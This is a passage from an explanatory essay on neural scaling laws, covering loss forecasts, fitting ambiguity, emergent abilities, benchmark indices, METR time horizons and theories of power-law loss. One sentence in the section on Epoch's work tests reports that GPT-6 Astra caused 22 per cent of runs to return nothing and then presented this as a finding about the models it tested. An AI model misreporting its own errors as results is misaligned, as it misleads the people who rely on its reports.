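Other people might not have made the same forecast. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several ways of predicting the seven largest Delphi runs from the 81 smaller ones. The Delphi team's own forecast missed by 0.018 on average. A plain Chinchilla formula, fitted to the smaller runs, missed by 0.149, which is more than the improvement the original formula predicts for Chinchilla from 100 times the compute. The best method in the comparison missed by only 0.009, but the runs it predicted had already finished. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) left more of the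 larger Delphi models out of the fit, and found that predictions of loss from compute became inaccurate. The accuracy of Delphi's forecast depended a lot on how the team did the fitting and on having large enough runs to fit.

Marin later registered a forecast for a different design, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model had 129 billion parameters, with 16 billion active at a time. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported a forecast loss of 2.252, and the finished model's loss was lower. The lower loss is good for people who want to use the model, but the forecast was still wrong.

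The public record of genuine forecasts is short, and it probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. A company that predicts its loss correctly has a good reason to publish, since investors and customers like to hear that large runs are predictable, but a company that misses can keep quiet without outsiders knowing it made a forecast. Marin avoids this problem for its own runs by publishing its predictions beforehand, but that doesn't show how often the large companies have been wrong.

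### How a good fit gives a bad forecast

The Chinchilla formula has five constants, and researchers often have to estimate them from few training runs. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Most of the papers that gave their number of data points had fewer than 50, and one had four. Only 13 of the 51 involved training a model with more than 2 billion parameters. The survey found no agreement on how far beyond the measured range a law can be trusted.

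With so little data, very different curves can pass through the same points. A curve with a high floor and a steep slope can look much like one with a low floor and a gentle slope until the models get much larger. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the formula in the usual way to four published sets of runs, including the Chinchilla reconstruction and Delphi. They then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest run. The compute required to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 for one set, and by as much as 146 for another.

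Part of that spread came from the fitting program, which often failed to find the best constants, as it had for Chinchilla, but even a perfect program would not remove all of it. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1 per cent of the best possible, yet their estimates of the compute required differed by a factor of 75. A forecaster who publishes one curve has in effect chosen it from many that fit almost equally well. Publishing the range would be more sensible, but few forecasters do.

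Predictions also depend on the form of the equation. The Chinchilla formula adds separate penalties for limited model size and limited data, so extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model is small or large. The 2020 equation let the effects of size and data interact. *Skaling* (2026) restored that interaction and compared the two forms on the same runs. Their errors on the most distant predictions were about equal when both were fitted to all the runs, but the Chinchilla form's error was six times as large when they were fitted to only an L-shaped selection of size and data combinations. A lab that skips some combinations to save money relies on the equation to estimate the missing results.

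Noise makes these problems worse. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that two runs differing only in their random starting point can differ in loss by about 0.02. At Chinchilla's scale, that is about 1 per cent of the loss, or roughly the improvement from doubling compute. Small runs can be noisy for other reasons too. Hoffmann and colleagues found that their formula was less accurate for runs that used little compute, and their fitting method treated those runs partly as outliers.

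Readers often can't tell which of these problems a published law has. Of the 51 papers in the survey, 19 came with analysis code and 17 with the scores or saved models needed to repeat the fit. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or operations, which had been a major cause of the field's mistakes in 2020.

### Training on the same text again

The Chinchilla formula treats every token as new. It was fitted to training runs that made less than one full pass through their text, so those runs provide almost no evidence about what happens when a lab starts to run out of new text. (Chinchilla itself went through Wikipedia 3.4 times, but Wikipedia was only 1 per cent of its training mix.) In the formula, adding parameters always lowers the loss, but in practice a large model trained repeatedly on a small collection of text eventually overfits, and its loss on new text rises. Kaplan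 and colleagues saw this in 2020, and their equation fitted poorly for their smallest collection, where one full pass took only 40 corrections to the model's parameters.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the effect of repeating training text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), using about 400 training runs. Up to four passes through the same text were nearly as good as the same amount of new text. After that, each pass added less, until further passes added nothing. Their formula keeps the general shape of the Chinchilla formula but replaces the token count D with an effective token count, which grows more and more slowly as the text repeats.

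That limit depends partly on the training recipe. When a model is trained on a fixed 200 million tokens of web text with standard settings, too many passes over the data or too many parameters will make the loss rise. With much stronger regularisation, which discourages memorising, the loss again falls smoothly as the model grows. A lab whose loss curve turns upward may therefore only need different settings. Similarly, the plateaus in Baidu's early experiments shrank once the team retuned the training.

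## Does a lower loss tell us what a model will be able to do?

Marin forecast the loss of its largest Delphi model to within 0.2 per cent, but a lab can't tell from such a forecast whether the finished model will be able to add two numbers or find a bug in a program. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that the probability a model gives to those answers rises from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by less than 0.0005, which is far less than the 0.02 or so by which two runs can differ through chance alone.

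### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better. If abilities emerge this way, a lab can't use small training runs to find out whether its next model will be dangerous or worth selling.

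Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from the scoring. A sum usually gets full marks only if every digit is right. If a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^10. The table also gives the loss on each step, treating each step as one token.

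| Chance of getting one step right | Loss per step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

As p rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the model goes from failing nearly nine times in ten to succeeding more often than not, though nothing inside it has changed suddenly. Small test sets make the jump look even sharper, because a model that solves one problem in a thousand will probably score zero on a test of 100 problems.

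Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how much of each answer was wrong, the scores improved smoothly with model size. Even the small models did better than chance when tested on many more problems. They also reviewed the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92 per cent appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

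The effect grows with the length of the task. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* gives the example of chip factories, where a wafer goes through hundreds or thousands of steps in a row. If each of 1,000 steps works 99.9 per cent of the time, 36.8 per cent of the product survives. If each works 99.99 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent survives. Similarly, a language model's 1,000-token answers could go from mostly useless to mostly right after an improvement that barely lowers its loss.

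All these calculations assume that errors are independent, and often they aren't. A model might get 80 per cent of its steps right because it does four tasks in five perfectly and gets every step of the fifth wrong. It would then complete 80 per cent of its tasks, rather than the 11 per cent expected if errors were independent. A model that checks its own work can also recover from a wrong step. To forecast the success rate, we would need to know both how common errors are and how they cluster, and the average loss gives only a rough idea of how common they are.

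"Mirage" is also a strange word for the jump from a user's point of view, since a program with one wrong line may not run at all. The reply matters more to forecasters, who can predict something that changes gradually, such as the logarithm of the success rate, and then convert the prediction back. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding results this way.

Lower loss predicts better performance on only some tasks. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of what researchers can learn from small models, careful choice of metric makes the relationship less irregular, but some irregularity remains. Multiple-choice tests show one reason. A model may raise the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.30, which lowers its loss on that answer, while the probability of a wrong answer rises from 0.15 to 0.35. The model then picks the wrong answer, so its score falls even though its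 loss on the right answer has improved.

### Can anyone forecast a test score?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked such forecasts on 46 tasks from a 2024 study that had reported reliable scaling. Downstream tasks are anything people test a model on after pretraining. For each task, they checked whether the score followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. It did for 18 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, the scores got worse as the loss fell, went up and down, scattered widely, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

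Scores on the same task could also follow different trends in different studies. Lourie and colleagues compared the 2024 results with those of another team that had used some of the same training text and ten of the same tests. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The two teams had set up the test differently, including the number of answers the model could choose from. The text used to measure loss also mattered. Which of two training collections looked better for answering questions about a passage depended on whether loss was measured on ordinary web pages or on computer code.

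The 39 per cent figure comes from one set of tasks and models, and it probably makes forecasting look harder than it is for a large lab. The second team's models had at most a billion parameters. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, their scores showed no trend because the models' losses were too close together, but a trend appeared in the study that covered a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may overcome some of the problems. Still, all these tests were well known, and a lab that assumed a smooth curve for each of them would have been wrong about most of them.

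Larger models can do worse on a task because they are better at predicting ordinary text. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, offered prizes for tasks on which scores fall as models grow. One winning task required models to end a quotation differently from the original, for example by finishing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Larger models are better at predicting the usual ending, so they are more likely to write "fonder" and fail. But when Wei and colleagues (2023) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters on 11 of the prize tasks, performance on six began to rise again with size. Extrapolating from smaller models would have given the wrong prediction for those six tasks.

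Loss is a better guide when the training text stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites work from 2025 in which models with the same pretraining loss had much the same abilities, whatever their size, design or even way of splitting text into tokens, as long as they had learned from the same data. That makes loss useful inside a lab that is comparing two designs. It is less useful for comparing companies, or one company's models across several years, because the data changes. OpenAI nonetheless proposed something like this in late 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*. The company published the perplexity of its successive base models and suggested it as a measure of progress. (Perplexity is the loss expressed as a number of equally likely choices.)

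In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how much information we discard by averaging a model's loss over tokens. They trained a small neural network to predict a model's scores on 66 tasks for the rest of a training run. Its inputs were the scores from the first fifth of the run and the probability the model gave to each of 256,000 tokens. Its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve to the average loss, was off by 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss. On MMLU, the usual method was off by 3.6 points, compared with 3.9 for guessing the average score from earlier runs.

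Hu and colleagues also trained a version that was given only the earlier scores, and another that was given those plus the average probability. The second version did worse on eight of the ten main tests. The comparison with the S-shaped curve is a little unfair, because the curve was fitted without the early scores of the run it was predicting. The problem was also easier than the one a company faces, since the run was already under way and the largest model had 12 billion parameters. When the researchers tested unfamiliar families of models, the S-shaped curve's error roughly quadrupled.

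### One number for many tests

Individual tests are erratic, and they also wear out. Once the best models score close to 100 per cent on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), it can no longer separate them. Epoch AI, the research group that corrected the Chinchilla formula, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The statistics come from school testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets an ability A. Each benchmark gets a difficulty d and a slope s, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

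1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − d))),

so a model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Epoch fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to a large table of published results. Two models need never have taken the same test, provided that other models link the tests they did take. The units are arbitrary. Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150, so a score of 174 does not mean 16 per cent more ability than GPT-5.

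In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would take a little over four months. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November noted that the new score beat the earlier trend.

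Small differences on the index call for some caution because the published scores change. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166 by late October, and GPT-6 Astra had 169 by November, presumably because Epoch had added results and refitted the scale. The single number also hides differences between fields. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167 in that field.

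### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often a model succeeds at each. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people take. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A horizon of three hours means the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person three hours. The model may need much less time.

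Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, listed METR's estimates up to that February.

| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that in May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours and warned that measurements at that level were noisy. For Opus 4.6, the uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the model's limit, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

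This uncertainty matters a lot for recent months and much less for the whole record. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 4.7 months. Replacing the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 with 5 or 66 hours changes that to 5.6 or 3.5 months, both of which are fast. Over the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the same range gives a doubling time anywhere from six weeks to eight months. People who saw an acceleration in early 2026 may have been right, but the estimates on this graph were too uncertain to show it.

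Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50 per cent is a low bar and that the graph covers only software. A higher bar shortens the horizon sharply. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. A model that succeeds half the time can still be useful when mistakes are easy to spot, as they often are in programming, but it is much less useful when somebody has to redo the task to check the result.

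METR has listed ways in which its tasks differ from real ones. A computer can mark all of them, none requires dealing with other people or programs, and mistakes have serious consequences in only a few. A model that couldn't do the tidy version of a job would hardly manage the messy one, so Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes too far in concluding, from these differences and the small number of people METR had timed, that the graph is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. But results on the tidy version do overstate how well models would do real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. On METR's tasks, a model from the spring had already reached a 50 per cent success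 rate on those that take a person about 16 hours.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used OpenAI's data to argue that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. He found that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's graph implied. Still, the same data show rapid improvement since March, when the two success rates were 23 and 13 per cent.

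### Trends against dates

METR's graph and Epoch's trend of 14 points a year both show progress over time. They aren't scaling laws, because they don't relate a model's abilities to the amount of compute used to train it.

A METR study published in November 2026, based on eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, shows how loosely compute and yearly progress can be connected. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an index of benchmarks, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the change to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and the acceleration is hard to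 see without the unreleased models, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also warned that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement.

### The same models at work

Epoch has tried to measure that exaggeration by giving models its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) described tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results against the requirements an employee would have to meet. The first round, in October, had six models and 11 tasks. The leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

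Many of the errors were errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing, then presented this as a finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a chart with too much information, even though it had been given many examples of Epoch's style.

The next round included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were roughly level at the top of the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's new model improved on its predecessor on the index but not on Epoch's tasks. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

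The zero is partly a result of how Epoch chooses its tasks. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A test that drops tasks as models master them will always consist of tasks models can't yet do. Task selection doesn't explain the 17-point gap, but that gap comes from a handful of tasks at one research group. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but describes it as bad at software engineering. An employer choosing between the two models would learn more from trying both on its own work than from the index.

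All-or-nothing scoring also applies when an employer needs the whole job done. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each of them 65 per cent of the time, it would deliver acceptable work about once in 75 attempts. At Fable 5.2's 82 per cent, it would succeed about once in seven attempts, and at 95 per cent, about three times in five. Real requirements aren't independent, and the last few are probably the hardest, so these numbers are not a forecast. But acceptance rates can apparently climb quickly from a low base. On the Remote Labor Index, where human judges compare an AI's work on paid freelance projects with a professional's, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects when the test came out. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best result at 15.8 per cent.

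## Why does loss follow a power law over so wide a range?

Labs have so far made their forecasts by extending the curve without knowing why it has its shape. A good explanation would be more useful, because it might show where the curve ends and whether better data or a different design could make it steeper.

A power law is an odd shape for the loss to follow. If every extra million parameters removed the same share of the remaining error, the loss would fall exponentially and soon reach its floor. In a power law, each doubling of the parameters removes the same share, so models of every size must still have plenty left to learn. Theories differ on whether what remains is finer detail, rarer skills, or connections between more distant words. According to some recent theories, the power law comes mainly from the network, not the data.

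### Finer detail

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, started from a textbook problem. Take a smooth function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and cut the space of possible inputs into cubes with sides of length s. That takes N = 1/s^d cubes. Inside each cube, replace the function with a linear approximation. The error is proportional to s^2, so the squared error is proportional to s^4. Since s = 1/N^(1/d),

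loss ∝ s^4 = 1/N^(4/d).

Many neural networks also compute piecewise linear functions, so Sharma and Kaplan let N stand for the number of parameters. A language model's loss gives the same exponent because, for small errors, the amount by which it exceeds its minimum also grows with the square of the error.

A picture has thousands of pixels, and if d were that large, the loss would hardly fall. The theory therefore assumes that real data lie close to a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions. Photographs of a cup, for example, each contain thousands of numbers but differ mostly in a few things, such as the camera's angle and distance and the light. The theory replaces d with the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of dimensions that matter for the task.

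This would also explain the wide range. Halving the side length of the cubes takes 2^d times as many parameters, which is 4 times as many in two dimensions and about a million billion times as many in 50. When the dimension is high, the loss falls slowly as the model grows, but it can keep falling over a very wide range of model sizes.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory on artificial data whose dimension they could control. A random "teacher" network turned between 2 and 19 inputs into an answer, and "student" networks of many sizes learned to imitate it. They calculated the exponent from the students' losses and separately estimated the dimension from the distances between neighbouring data points inside the trained students. The dimension was close to 4 divided by the exponent, as predicted. The theory also correctly predicted that when a task consisted of independent parts, the part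 with the most dimensions set the exponent, whatever the total. Results from a simple image classifier agreed well with the theory on one standard image set, but the trends on three others were less clear.

The theory matched language poorly. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for model size implies a dimension of about 53, but the measured dimension in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters was above 90. The theory allows this, because the loss can fall faster than 4/d if the data have some extra simplicity, but that makes its prediction hard to refute. The method for measuring dimension is also unreliable above about 20. Kaplan's fit also left out a floor for the loss. The Chinchilla fit, which includes one, has an exponent of 0.34, which implies a dimension of only about 12 and makes the mismatch much worse.

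*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) traced the exponents for data as well as model size to the same intrinsic dimension. In its experiments, merging the categories in an image-sorting task into broader ones did not change the data exponent. This suggests that networks mostly learn the structure of the inputs, whatever the labels are.

### Rarer skills

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that prediction depends on many separate facts and skills, which they called quanta, and that a model either has or lacks each one. They assumed that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that the k-th most useful quantum helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(a+1). Word frequencies follow a similar pattern, called Zipf's law, in which the k-th most common word appears roughly 1/k times as often as the most common one.

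Suppose that lacking a quantum costs the same amount of loss each time it is needed. A model that has learned the first n quanta then loses only on the rest, and the loss above the floor is proportional to

1/(n+1)^(a+1) + 1/(n+2)^(a+1) + ...

For large n, this sum is close to the area under the curve 1/k^(a+1) from n onwards, which is 1/(a n^a). The loss above the floor therefore falls as 1/n^a. If a is 0.34, a model with ten times as many skills still has 46 per cent of the loss above the floor, because so many rare skills remain.

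If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the exponent for model size is a. For data, Michaud and colleagues assumed that a model learns a quantum once it has appeared a fixed number of times in training. In D tokens, the nth quantum appears a number of times proportional to D/n^(a+1). Setting that number equal to the threshold shows that n grows as D^(1/(a+1)), so the exponent for data is a/(a+1).

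Together, the assumptions about parameters and data imply that the data exponent is smaller than the size exponent, but the best-known measurements show that it is larger. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, the size exponent is 0.348, which implies a data exponent of 0.258, but the fitted value is 0.366. Kaplan and colleagues' size exponent implies a data exponent of 0.071, but they measured 0.095. At least one of the assumptions must be too simple.

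The theory is still attractive because it explains how a model can gain abilities suddenly while its average loss falls smoothly. Michaud and colleagues showed this by training small networks on 500 artificial tasks. Each task was to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a string was odd or even. They made some tasks much more common than others, according to a power law. The networks learned each task abruptly, generally starting with the common ones, and the average loss followed a power law.

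The results were less clear for real language models. Michaud and colleagues measured the losses of Pythia, a public family of models, on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. The theory can explain this if most tokens depend on many skills at once, but the team acknowledged that learning might simply be gradual.

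They also tried to find quanta inside the smallest Pythia model by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters would change to improve each prediction. In one group, the tokens continued a numbered sequence. On logarithmic axes, the sizes of the groups fell with a slope of −1.24, compared with −1.08 predicted from the models' losses, and the team put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The agreement is weaker than it looks because the exponent a is only the part of the slope beyond 1, so the comparison is between 0.24 and 0.08.

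Power-law frequencies also occur outside language. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that the frequency of board positions follows a power law when AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself board games, plays Connect Four or Pentago.

### Too many features for the space

In the quanta theory, a small model lacks the rarer skills. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* describes another possibility, from a 2025 paper with Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, in which a small model represents nearly everything, but imprecisely.

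A transformer represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width, and each feature of the text as a direction in that m-dimensional space. At most m directions can all be at right angles to one another. The model can represent many more than m features by using directions that are nearly at right angles, an arrangement called superposition, but then reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

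The squares of the m coordinates of an arrow of length one add up to one, so each square averages 1/m. The squared overlap between two random directions therefore averages 1/m too. Since loss grows with the square of a small error, interference between features adds a term to the loss that falls as 1/m, even if their frequencies don't follow a power law.

Liu reports that a toy model with no layers between its input and output behaved this way. In real language models, the average overlap between the directions for different tokens kept shrinking as predicted, with no sign of levelling off. Nobody knows how many features a language model needs, so we can't say at what width interference would stop mattering.

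### An exponent calculated from the text

Until 2026, no theory had calculated the exponent for a modern language model from measurements of ordinary text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) did this for the data exponent. In the paper's explanation, more training text lets a model use words from further back in a passage.

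They needed two measurements. One is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which they described as 1/n^β. The other is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more of the preceding text. They assumed that, with n preceding tokens, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its final limit by an amount that falls as 1/n^γ. Wolfgang Hilberg, a German telecommunications engineer, had proposed a similar law in 1990, using data on English that Claude Shannon published in 1951.

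A model can learn a link between tokens only if the link stands out from chance. In a sample of D tokens, chance fluctuations are proportional to 1/√D. The link at distance n stands out when 1/n^β is larger than that, so the usable distance grows as D^(1/(2β)). Putting this distance into 1/n^γ gives

loss above the floor ∝ 1/D^(γ/(2β)).

The team measured both constants for two collections: TinyStories, short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles.

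| Text | γ | β | Predicted data exponent | Data needed to double the usable distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 3.4 times |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 3.7 times |

They then trained small transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions, within the margins of error, for all eight points on the WikiText curve and for up to the first ten of twelve on TinyStories. They also ran a harder test than matching one slope. They plotted a separate learning curve for each context length, then rescaled the curves using β and γ. The curves looked quite different before rescaling and nearly coincided afterward.

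The formula has no constants that the team could adjust to fit the learning curves, but the measurements involved some choices. There are too many possible contexts to count, so the team estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Several kinds of network gave consistent values, including some that weren't transformers, so γ seems to be a property of the text. For WikiText, the links weakened at one rate up to about 32 tokens and at another beyond that, and the team used the first rate.

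The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the text within the usable distance. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed this for contexts of up to 12 tokens. Even their largest training sets gave a usable distance of only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once, and the team called this gap the most pressing open question.

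### Power laws from data without any

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) tested whether loss can follow a power law when the data contain none. They built a network by joining 50,000 random pairs among about 8,000 points, then generated sequences by moving repeatedly from a point to a randomly chosen neighbour. They trained a small transformer to predict the next point. All the points appeared about equally often in the sequences, and the correlation between steps fell exponentially with the distance between them.

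The loss still followed power laws, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. The power laws fit better than exponential curves, with squared error about 7 times smaller for model size and 24 times smaller for data.

It is hard to see how the manifold theory could explain this, because the points are arbitrary labels with no distances between them, so there is no obvious surface for a larger model to divide more finely. If each point's set of neighbours counts as a quantum, the quanta theory predicts that loss would fall in a straight line instead of a power law. All the quanta would be about equally useful, so each one learned would lower the loss by the same amount until the model had learned them all. The explanation from longer contexts doesn't apply either, because only the current point affects the next one.

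Both theories could still be right about language, since different causes can produce similar curves. But a power law in the loss is no longer good evidence for a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws might develop inside the network during training, and that larger networks might be systematically easier to train, but they leave both ideas for later work.

They calculate that if someone predicted the next point by counting past moves, the gap between the loss and its floor would shrink as 1/D because of ordinary sampling error. So a power law with an exponent near 1 needs no special structure in the data. The much smaller exponent in language still needs explaining, and the data do seem to matter there.

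The team trained two-layer transformers on data that became steadily more like language. The exponent for model size averaged 0.98 on sequences generated from a table of which token follows which, 0.55 on text generated by a one-layer transformer, and 0.50 on text generated by a two-layer one. The data exponent fell less, from 0.55 to 0.46. On real text, the exponents were about 0.50 for size and 0.41 for data under similar settings, but the size exponent was only 0.35 with a more conventional training set-up. These experiments were small, and the results on random sequences depended on careful tuning.

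### Are the exponents always the same?

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, June 2026) argues that the design of transformers fixes the exponents of the power laws. On this view, different text or a modified architecture changes only the constants in front, such as A and B in the Chinchilla formula.

Their argument combines the 1/m law for width with one for depth and one for training time. Most layers of a transformer seem to make similar small corrections, and if their errors are independent, averaging over ℓ layers reduces the squared error as 1/ℓ. The law for training time comes from softmax, the operation that turns a network's scores into probabilities. As the predictions become more confident, the training updates shrink, and the loss above its final level falls as one over the cube root of training time. If each step uses new text, training time is roughly proportional to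 D.

A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. When width and depth grow together, the parameter count N is proportional to m³, so a loss that falls as 1/m falls as 1/N^(1/3). Both exponents in the Chinchilla formula should then be one third, not far from the published 0.34 and 0.28 or the corrected 0.348 and 0.366. If a lab increases parameters and tokens by the same factor, the loss above the floor falls as 1/C^(1/6), where C is compute, so halving that loss takes 64 times as much compute.

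Liu and Gore fitted these laws to three families of models, including Pythia and the reconstructed Chinchilla runs. The evidence is strongest for training time. When they let the exponent vary for four Pythia models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37. The Pythia models cover too small a range of widths and depths to settle the other two laws.

The Chinchilla data are more ambiguous. Liu fitted about 200 of the runs without fixing any of the exponents and got 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model size in the same data, and most of their data exponents lay between 0.3 and 0.6, with an average of 0.41. Their experiments with increasingly realistic text are also evidence against fixed exponents, at least for small models.

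Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents of 0.14 and 0.19 are also a problem for the argument. Liu and Gore suggest that these exponents apply early in training, while a model's predictions are still vague, and that the steeper law applies later. If so, the learning curve for a single dataset should steepen as training continues. A longer run on TinyStories or WikiText could test this.

*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) traces power laws in the tables of numbers inside trained networks to a combination of the data, the training process and the structure of the model. If the data were the only cause, different designs trained on the same data should develop similar power laws, but the measurements cited in the paper show that they don't. For the loss itself, though, Hestness and colleagues' two word-predicting networks had matching exponents,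 which favours the data as the cause.

If text sets the exponent, a lab might steepen its curve by choosing better text. If Liu and Gore are right, better text and training methods can only lower the curve, and steepening it requires changing the basic design. They also think pretraining is limited more by the number of training steps than by the supply of new text, so labs could reuse text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeated passes over the same text eventually stop helping, which counts against this, although Liu and Gore do require the text to be plentiful and varied to begin with.

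### Is it really a power law?

Most of these theories try to explain an exponent, but the exponent depends on the method used to fit the curve. Kaplan and colleagues' power law for model size covers at least a 100,000-fold range in parameter count, but with an exponent of 0.076, loss falls by a factor of only about 2.4. Many smooth curves look alike over such a small drop. Hodgkinson and colleagues similarly note that, for frequencies, several other distributions can be impossible to distinguish from a power law in practice.

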